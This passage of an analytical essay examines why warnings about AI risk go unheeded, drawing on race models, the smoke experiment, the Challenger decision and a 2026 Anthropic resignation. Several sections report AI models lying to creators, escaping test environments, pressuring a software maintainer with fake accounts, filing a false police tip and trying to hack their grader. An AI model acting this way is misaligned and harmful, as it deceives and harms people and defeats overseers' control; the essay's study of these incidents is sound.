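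More elaborate models mostly agree that enough shared danger can stop a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and finds that as the perceived cost of losing control rises, a race can give way to a problem of trust and then to a pause that suits both. In some cases, though, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Two of the seven researchers have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that care only about profit, when a disaster would end both companies' profits. Both race when the risk is low, the leader waits for safety to catch up when it is high, and either can happen in between. A lower discount rate favours restraint, because a patient company cares more about the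 future profits it could lose.

In one model, restraint is harder when companies can hide what they have built, because a company that cheats can gain a bigger lead before its rival responds. An employee who reveals a secret project might therefore make a pause easier to sustain, but the disclosure could also frighten a rival into cutting corners.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. A greater shared risk does not deter players in that race, because waiting is worth so little to them. Much of the disagreement between the models is therefore about how much the winner gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else, since rivals could steal the technology or sabotage the leader. They lower the payoffs for racing to reflect this doubt and the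 shared danger, and say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But in their revised table, a player still never does worse by racing, and does better if the other side races. Their case therefore also depends on another claim they defend, that showing restraint makes a rival less likely to race.

An experiment gives some support to that claim. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 people in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised that player's chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it after their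 opponent had done so, and tended to do so more when they were behind. The researchers hadn't planned these last comparisons. Each player's risk also fell on that player alone, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a disaster that would hit everyone.

### What leaders say about their rivals

In July 2025 the US government put the words "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor reported. That September he called on the leading companies to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

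President Trump refused to slow AI development. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and he wanted to keep it that way (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, also wanted the United States to move as fast as possible, though without releasing unsafe products, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* (Free Press Journal).

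Trump also argued that people were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). If the danger isn't real, there is little reason to slow down for safety, with or without China. Rivalry is needed to explain why people who think the danger is real don't act.

Amodei's position fits the second table well. He said that one company acting alone would not be enough, and asked for common standards among democracies, negotiations with China, and an exemption from US competition law so that rivals could coordinate. Altman accepted that the change would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). This suggests that rivalry doesn't always determine how companies respond, although a company risks less by endorsing a joint slowdown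 than by slowing down alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people who cite China as their reason are really motivated by it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that people didn't give this reason when OpenAI began, and that anyone who sincerely feared both outcomes would at least propose a treaty. Amodei has partly met that test by asking for negotiations.

A joint pause needs trust, which is scarce. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, concluded that the American companies wanted to keep their market dominance. David Sacks made much the same accusation in Washington. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Chinese AI experts rejected these calls in December and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures.

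### When the danger is close

Discounting the future doesn't explain why people dismiss warnings of danger that is close. In September 2026 Amodei said that within six to 12 months AI could be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss of 1,000 a year from now counts as 952, and at 20% it counts as 833. To shrink it to 162, as a 20% rate does to a loss ten years away, a listener would have to discount at about 520% a year. AI companies don't discount at close to that rate, since they spend billions on data centres that take years to pay for themselves.

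Discounting explains the neglect of older warnings better than the neglect of recent ones. When Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960, a loss of 1,000 that lay 60 years ahead counted as only about 54 at a 5% annual discount rate. People who still think the danger is decades away may discount it today, but they have first rejected the forecast that it is close because they read the evidence differently.

Short terms in office are not a much better explanation. A disaster within a year would fall well within Trump's term, though it might still seem remote to a member of Congress facing an election in seven weeks. Slow institutions are a separate problem. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. A legislature that slow could respond too late to a danger one year away even if its members cared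 a great deal about the next century.

Short timelines don't remove rivalry between AI companies, and can make it stronger. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival. If the decisive system is ten years away, the company can pause for six months and still have time to rebuild its lead. If the system is one year away, it may not have time. A warning that very powerful AI is close also implies that the rewards of building it are close, and some listeners will respond by speeding up. But rivalry mainly explains why some people accept a warning without acting on it, so other people's disbelief needs a different explanation.

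### The claims of the present

Putting the present first isn't always short-sighted. Families whose homes have flooded need help now, and Healy and Malhotra see voters' support for relief as a sign of competence, even though they think the balance is wrong. Faster AI progress could also bring cures and economic growth sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing, but they include in it the argument that safety researchers may need more capable systems to study, so a pause could delay their work too.

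To weigh these benefits against the danger, suppose that a one-year pause would delay treatments that save a million lives a year. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. That is a tiny fraction of the risk the typical researcher estimated in the 2023 survey, but a one-sided pause might not reduce the risk even that much.

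## How warnings are lost inside groups and organisations

A group can fail to act on a danger even if its members are unselfish, unprejudiced and want to survive. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When the other two people in the room were actors told to stay calm, only 10% did.

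In a third version, three real participants sat together, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. If each of them had been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have done so about 98% of the time, since the chance of all three failing to report it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%.

Most of the students who stayed put didn't think there was a fire. Grace (2021) quotes Latané and Darley's description of how these students explained the smoke. Their explanations included steam, air-conditioning vapour and, from two people, a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Almost all of the students who stayed said they had paid little or no attention to the others in the room. In such a group, each person is privately unsure, sees that everyone else looks calm, and concludes that nothing is wrong, without realising that the others are doing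 the same. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

There were few groups, and later research has narrowed the result. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of other people made less difference when a situation looked dangerous. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* adds that the presence of others can even make people more likely to help, and that someone intervened in nine out of ten incidents in security camera footage of public violence from three countries. That figure doesn't necessarily contradict Latané and Darley, because a street may hold many bystanders. If ten people each have a 20% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 89% of the time. A fight is also hard to mistake for something harmless, whereas smoke from a vent could be steam, and most evidence about the dangers of AI is more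 like the smoke.

### Whether AI needs a fire alarm

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain why people who worry about AI don't act. Fire alarms are usually false, so they are weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. People still leave the building when an alarm sounds, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that no advance in AI short of artificial general intelligence itself would have this effect, because sceptics can always explain an advance away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

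Yudkowsky argues that experts can't be relied on to raise the alarm. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He concluded that most people who were sure about the next few decades had no model of progress to base their confidence on.

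These stories are good reasons to distrust confident reassurance, but they don't show that a technology is near. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when flight really was fifty years away.

He also suggested that people check their own hesitation by imagining that everyone else accepted the same estimate of when the technology would arrive and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, the hesitation was about other people's opinions, not the evidence.

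Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers at AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms don't work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms save people mainly because they wake people up, because they are unbearably loud, and because schools or employers have ordered everyone to leave when one sounds.

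Grace proposes instead that concern normally builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Scientists became concerned about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in roughly this way, without a single event that convinced everyone. Fear of embarrassment slows the process but doesn't stop it. Grace also suggests that people may judge danger better in groups than alone, when they may panic over nothing. The smoke experiment can't rule this out, because there was no fire.

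Later events support parts of both Yudkowsky's and Grace's arguments. In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that shortly before the end, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and people are still arguing about how close the danger is. But worrying about extinction has gradually become respectable, as one would expect from Grace's account. Embarrassment can't explain much of the inaction by chief executives who have already signed a public warning. They may still disagree about how to respond, which Grace points out can happen even when people hear the same alarm.

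The most useful part of Grace's reply is about who decides how to respond to an alarm, and when. A dean can require students to leave whenever the alarm sounds without looking frightened, because there is no smoke in the dean's office. Similarly, an AI company could decide in advance which test results would stop a project and who would have the authority to stop it.

### The Challenger teleconference

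The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. When a booster ignited, the joint flexed and the O-rings had to spring into the gap almost at once, but cold rubber is stiffer and responds more slowly.

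Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had been worried for a year. After a launch at 53°F in January 1985, they found that a lot of hot gas had blown past the first ring in some joints. That July one of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to the company's vice-president of engineering, Bob Lund, that a failure could kill the crew. On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, the engineers persuaded Lund, and Thiokol advised NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F.

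The case they presented had two obvious weaknesses. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Thiokol had used the same data to support earlier launches, and gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, later testified to the Presidential Commission that the data were not totally conclusive but "were going in the wrong direction", and that the conditions were far outside Thiokol's experience.

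Better evidence was available, but nobody had put it together. All three earlier launches below 61°F had damaged O-rings, compared with only 4 of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there was only about a 2% chance that the three coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. The engineers had focused on flights with damage, so their charts left out the many warm flights without damage, which were the best evidence that warmth protected the seals.

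NASA's managers objected strongly to the advice. Normally a contractor had to show that a launch was safe, but Boisjoly and Lund both testified that this time they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold weather.

The rule for acting on uncertain warnings shows how much this reversal mattered. Suppose waiting for a warmer day would have cost $1 million and losing the shuttle $2 billion, leaving aside the crew. Waiting would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. The engineers had more than enough evidence of a reduction that large, though not enough to prove that the seals would fail.

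Thiokol asked for a break to discuss the matter privately. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, argued against launching, but only the four managers voted, and Lund changed his mind. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly called this private discussion an unethical way to make the decision. The company then told NASA that it supported the launch, but McDonald refused to sign the recommendation.

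The Presidential Commission found that the NASA officials with the final say on launching Challenger didn't know about the original advice against it or the engineers' continuing opposition. It judged it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The managers who heard the warning had rejected it and then didn't pass it on to these officials.

Boisjoly gave the commission internal documents and testified about the teleconference. Thiokol told Congress that it was proud of the employees who had testified, and named him among them. But Boisjoly said that managers cut him off from redesigning the joint and that colleagues shunned him. He went on sick leave with post-traumatic stress and never returned to the company. He sued Thiokol without success. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom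 and responsibility, and he spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years researching the Challenger disaster and concluded in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* that it resulted from a mistake, not misconduct. She had expected to find something like the familiar account, in which managers under pressure to keep to a schedule overruled engineers who knew better. The commission's report had made NASA look like a typical case of misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

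Vaughan called the process behind the mistake "the normalisation of deviance". The original design assumed that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. When engineers found damage on an early flight, they investigated, calculated that the ring could survive much worse, and noted that there was a second ring behind it. They classified the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again and returned safely. That amount of damage became the new standard, and the next team judged slightly worse damage against it instead of against the original design. Everyone could follow the official procedures at each step and still accept damage that the designers would have rejected.

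The shuttle's 24 safe flights were some evidence of safety, but not much. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of losing the shuttle, there would still have been a 38% chance of all 24 returning safely. The flights also gave no information about how the seals would behave in temperatures colder than at any previous launch.

NASA repeated the pattern when pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's external fuel tank and hitting the craft, and managers came to treat this as routine, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes. In 2003, foam damage to the wing of the shuttle Columbia killed another seven people.

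In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, his review of Vaughan's book, the philosopher Robert Allinson argued that her account excuses the people responsible by reducing the launch to business as usual, carried out by administrators merely following bureaucratic habits. His concern is fair. Boisjoly and McDonald worked in the same culture and still objected, so the culture didn't make agreement inevitable.

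Vaughan's explanation is probably right about the years before the launch, when, according to the Presidential Commission, managers first failed to recognise the joint problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The familiar story fits the evening before the launch better, because managers knew their engineers objected and overruled them under pressure from a customer. The earlier acceptance of the risk also weakened the engineers' position that evening, since NASA could ask why Thiokol had approved previous flights on the same data.

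The two accounts call for different remedies. If managers knowingly take an unacceptable risk, an organisation can punish them or give engineers a veto. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) examines the limits of the "amoral calculator" model, in which people break rules after weighing what they could gain and lose. Punishment can't deter people who sincerely think they are following the rules. They need a limit that they can't gradually redefine, or an outsider who compares the latest results with the original design.

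Measuring a danger doesn't help much if nobody has decided which measurement would mean stopping. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told managers that repeated dives could damage the submersible's carbon-fibre hull, and that monitoring was not enough because the hull could fail in milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. The company made a few more deep dives without incident, but in June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing everyone aboard.

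### Why employees keep quiet

Boisjoly and Lochridge both spoke up, but many employees don't. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 people about raising problems at work, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their superiors. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. Some feared punishment, such as losing a promotion or their job, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference. The sample was small and most of the concerns were ordinary, such as a colleague's poor performance, so the percentages may not apply to engineers who fear a disaster.

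Employees may stay silent because they are afraid or because they think that speaking is futile, and protecting them from retaliation only addresses the fear. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2% chance that a report will change anything and a 20% chance that it will damage her career. Even if perfect legal protection removed the risk to her career, she might decide that a 2% chance of changing anything isn't worth weeks of arguments. If she had seen managers act on a colleague's report, she might put that chance at 30% and accept some risk to her career.

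There is some evidence of this kind of silence at AI companies. Four of the 13 current and former employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter were working at OpenAI at the time, and all four signed anonymously. They apparently thought it was risky to criticise their employer under their own names. But neither the letter nor the 2023 statement on extinction can show how many other people kept quiet.

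Employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems that they haven't shared with senior management. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about independent checks on whether a company follows its own safety policy, drawing on research into audits in other industries. The paper also lists employee self-censorship among the practical obstacles to such reviews. Talking to a reviewer can reduce an employee's fear of a particular boss, but an employee who expects the boss to read the report may be just as careful as before.

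### Whether AI incidents become routine

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are getting used to alarming behaviour by AI. They recall that in 2010 some people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug". They expect that when a model tries a little harder to escape, people will treat it as old news.

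Yudkowsky and Soares describe a pattern in which people first hear an alarm when the evidence is weak, reasonably dismiss it, and then keep dismissing it as the evidence gets stronger. They call it the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Hardly anyone agreed with him. The effect resembles the normalisation of deviance, except that engineers at NASA investigated each anomaly in detail before accepting it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies can't investigate properly because nobody understands the models well enough, and that the companies simply retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

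Events in 2026 count against the strongest version of this claim. In July, during a UK AI Security Institute test with internet access switched on, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute took the incident seriously enough to investigate it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario under different conditions and found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. The investigation didn't reveal exactly what had gone wrong inside the model.

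In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But according to *Fortune*, the company took two months to detect and report one of these incidents, in which a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

These responses don't refute the Lemoine effect, because the incidents were more serious than the earlier ones. Models had acted on real websites and against real people instead of in invented scenarios. People might be getting used to each kind of incident but still react to a worse kind. To test this, someone would have to compare responses to similarly serious incidents in different years.

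A clearer sign of normalisation would be a company reaching a limit it had set in advance and then raising it. By May 2025, 12 AI companies had published safety frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues, so outsiders can compare old versions with new ones and see which limits have moved. A company may have good reasons for moving a limit, such as finding that a test measured the wrong thing, but NASA's engineers also thought they had good reasons each time they accepted a little more damage to the O-rings.

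## A test case: the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within about a day his post had more than 100 million views. Other employees had left the same companies with similar messages and attracted far less attention. The case is therefore a rough test of the explanations for why warnings are dismissed, since a good explanation should also help show why people listened this time.

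### What Coxon said

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he said he was leaving the industry. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called their safety work inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, not fake. He said that researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

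paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog, quotes more of the thread. Coxon wrote that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", and that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on improving models.

Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. The sacrifice was real, but he had been at the company for only about four months and still owned shares in OpenAI. Those shares complicate his motives a little, because new regulation might lower their value, while damage to Anthropic alone might raise it.

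Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in overseeing its models. He was a good witness to what his colleagues believed, but less of an authority on whether alignment would fail, because that was not his field.

Little of this was new. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported on a 38-page essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage. Coxon mainly added his testimony that people inside the companies meant such statements, which sceptics had often taken for marketing.

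### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years.

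Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate covering ten years, whereas Coxon wrote about the end of the decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. The two men agreed about the kind of danger, but Hubinger's number isn't enough to conclude that the danger is as close as many readers of Coxon's post probably assumed.

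According to paddo, Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Amodei went much further on 13 September, when he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

### Calls for action in Congress

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan committee on AI.

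House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four session days left before the election on 3 November, followed by a six-week recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027, if they won a majority.

Bullis counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers of Congress by 14 September, some meant to help the industry grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The table lists the proposals most closely connected with the debate over Coxon's warning.

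| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Bill by Senators Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | Let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk | In preparation in September |
| Representative Ted Lieu's bill | Require a "kill switch" that a person can use to shut down an AI system | Before the House in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in September, not law by November |
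| New York City Council bills | Let people harmed by AI sue developers in some cases, require outside checks on some systems, and reward whistleblowers | Under consideration in October |

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar together on one bill. But work on that bill had begun before he resigned, and federal AI bills rarely become law. The News International also reported that one recent Congress had considered more than 150 AI bills and passed none. If each bill had an independent 2% chance of becoming law, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one passing, so the typical chance was probably lower. A bill backed by the Senate majority leader should do better than a typical one, but this record is a good reason not to assume it will become law.

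In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders was still urging a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

### Trump's change of tone

President Trump was hostile at first. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes him as calling the case for slowing down a "sick conspiracy" the same day and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

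Three weeks later Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

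Trump had gone from denying the danger to acknowledging some of it, but his opposition to strict rules had hardly changed. Nobody has shown why he shifted. Coxon may have influenced him, but so may the summer's AI incidents and the voters he had to face in November.

### What the companies promised

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours. The rest of Amodei's plan depended on rival companies and governments.

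Coxon and Amodei agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Anthropic made a bigger sacrifice in November. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and there is no evidence that Coxon's resignation caused it either. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

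### A hearing in New York

New York City's council questioned the companies before Congress did. Its speaker, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, the day Senator Moreno wrote to Amodei complaining about "panic-inducing" commentary. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the planned witnesses also included Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

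Meta had agreed early on to appear. The other three agreed after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. The council did subpoena SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded to its requests. This subpoena is the clearest example of a binding response to the warning. It could make a company appear and answer questions, but could not change how the company trained its models.

### Why this warning spread

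The closest comparison is with Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. By paddo's count, Sharma's announcement had about 1 million views, while Coxon's first post had reached 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew about 6 million. Views don't measure how many people saw a post or were convinced by it, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. Sharma and Coxon both worked for Anthropic and warned about similar dangers, so neither the employer nor the subject can explain the gap between them.

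In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Before these incidents, anyone who warned about AI escaping control had to rely mostly on arguments and invented test scenarios.

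Amodei also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He gave this acceleration and the Hugging Face incident as the two reasons he now wanted to slow down. His explanation suggests that Coxon deserves little credit for the essay, although the resignation could still have affected when Amodei published it.

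The approaching election probably matters less. It gave members of Congress a reason to comment on whatever voters were talking about, but it doesn't explain why voters were talking about Coxon. Publicity may have helped the thread get started, though plenty of planned announcements get little attention. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes.

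Hubinger's reply was another difference, and both paddo and The News International treat support from serving employees as the main reason for the response. They may be right, but he replied while the thread was still spreading, so his contribution can't be separated from Coxon's in the view counts. The incidents alone cannot explain the response, because they had been public for weeks before dozens of lawmakers spoke within three days. With only one case, the best guess is that the incidents and faster progress made people readier to believe such a warning, and that Coxon and his colleagues gave them an occasion to say so.

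### How the five explanations fare

Reasonable doubt about whether the companies' warnings were sincere explains some of the change. Suppose a member of Congress thought there was a 50% chance that the warnings were marketing, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1% if they were marketing and 6% if they were sincere, for an overall estimate of 3.5%. If she thought a resignation backed by serving colleagues was five times as likely when the warnings were sincere, she should become 83% confident that they were, and raise her estimate of the risk to about 5.2%. That could matter if she was already close to acting, but the increase is small compared with the jump in attention. The summer's incidents were arguably better evidence, because they showed what models did rather than what employees believed.

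Not everyone changed their mind. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their credibility. Extreme claims do need more evidence than modest ones, but investigating a weak warning is often worthwhile even when acting on it isn't. The lawmaker thought it would be "a waste" to have staff learn a lot about AI when a new committee could do the work, and so wanted to leave the investigation to somebody else, much like the bystanders in the smoke experiment.

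Pluralistic ignorance, one of the ways groups lose warnings, is the best explanation of why colleagues joined in. If Coxon was right about executives, many people in the companies were more frightened than they sounded. Once one person says so openly, it becomes easier for others who have been hiding the same view to reveal it too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade. But the company heads had signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, so the fear was hardly a secret. Pluralistic ignorance also doesn't explain why the cascade began after Coxon's resignation and not after Sharma's. The events of the summer are again the obvious candidate for explaining that.

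On the simplest account of self-interest, a company preparing to sell shares would deny the danger, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with his critic. Self-interest better explains the terms on which he agreed, since letting evaluators in is much less damaging to the business than accepting a ban. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic should not set the pace because it is winning the race and preparing a share offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticised a draft bill leaked from the company because it would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. The six-week delay is harder to explain by self-interest, unless Anthropic expected to gain more from its reputation for caution than it lost by waiting.

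Prejudice between groups is a weaker explanation. People tend to accept criticism more readily from insiders, but Leike and Sharma were insiders too. The support from Hubinger and Marks fits this explanation better, because they had not made themselves outsiders by resigning. Party loyalty may help explain why Democrats led the calls for new rules and why Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces". It explains less about Cruz, a conservative Republican who had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI and now wanted a federal law.

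Short-term thinking about the election calendar and rivalry explains why so little happened after people listened. The House was about to leave Washington, and Trump objected that slowing down would help China. Coxon himself described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first". Timing can't account for the difference in attention between his warning and Sharma's, though. A danger within a few years should attract more attention than one decades away, but Sharma had given his warning only seven months earlier.

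Organisational silence and stronger evidence best explain why people heard this warning, while rivalry and the political calendar best explain why the response stopped short of a law. A warning like this can therefore convince the public without persuading those who have the power to act.

### Why whistleblower law hardly mattered

Coxon, whom newspapers called a whistleblower, disclosed what he and his colleagues believed about a technology that their employer could lawfully build. He did not reveal a crime, a broken rule or a concealed accident, and he told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety. A statute that protects reports of violations to a regulator would therefore have covered little of what he said.

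Coxon had also resigned before he spoke, so Anthropic could no longer demote or dismiss him. Hubinger and Marks still worked there when they publicly agreed with him, so they risked both. Protection from retaliation would have helped them more than Coxon, but only if the law covered employees who warn that their company's product might kill everyone but don't allege any wrongdoing.

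## What an AI employee may lawfully disclose

Coxon broke no law by posting his warning, and it wouldn't be a crime for most AI employees to say in public that their work frightens them. They might still lose their jobs or face a lawsuit. The US Constitution protects speech from governments, not from private employers, and in nearly every state a company can dismiss someone for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. It can also ask employees to sign a contract promising silence.

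### OpenAI's exit agreements

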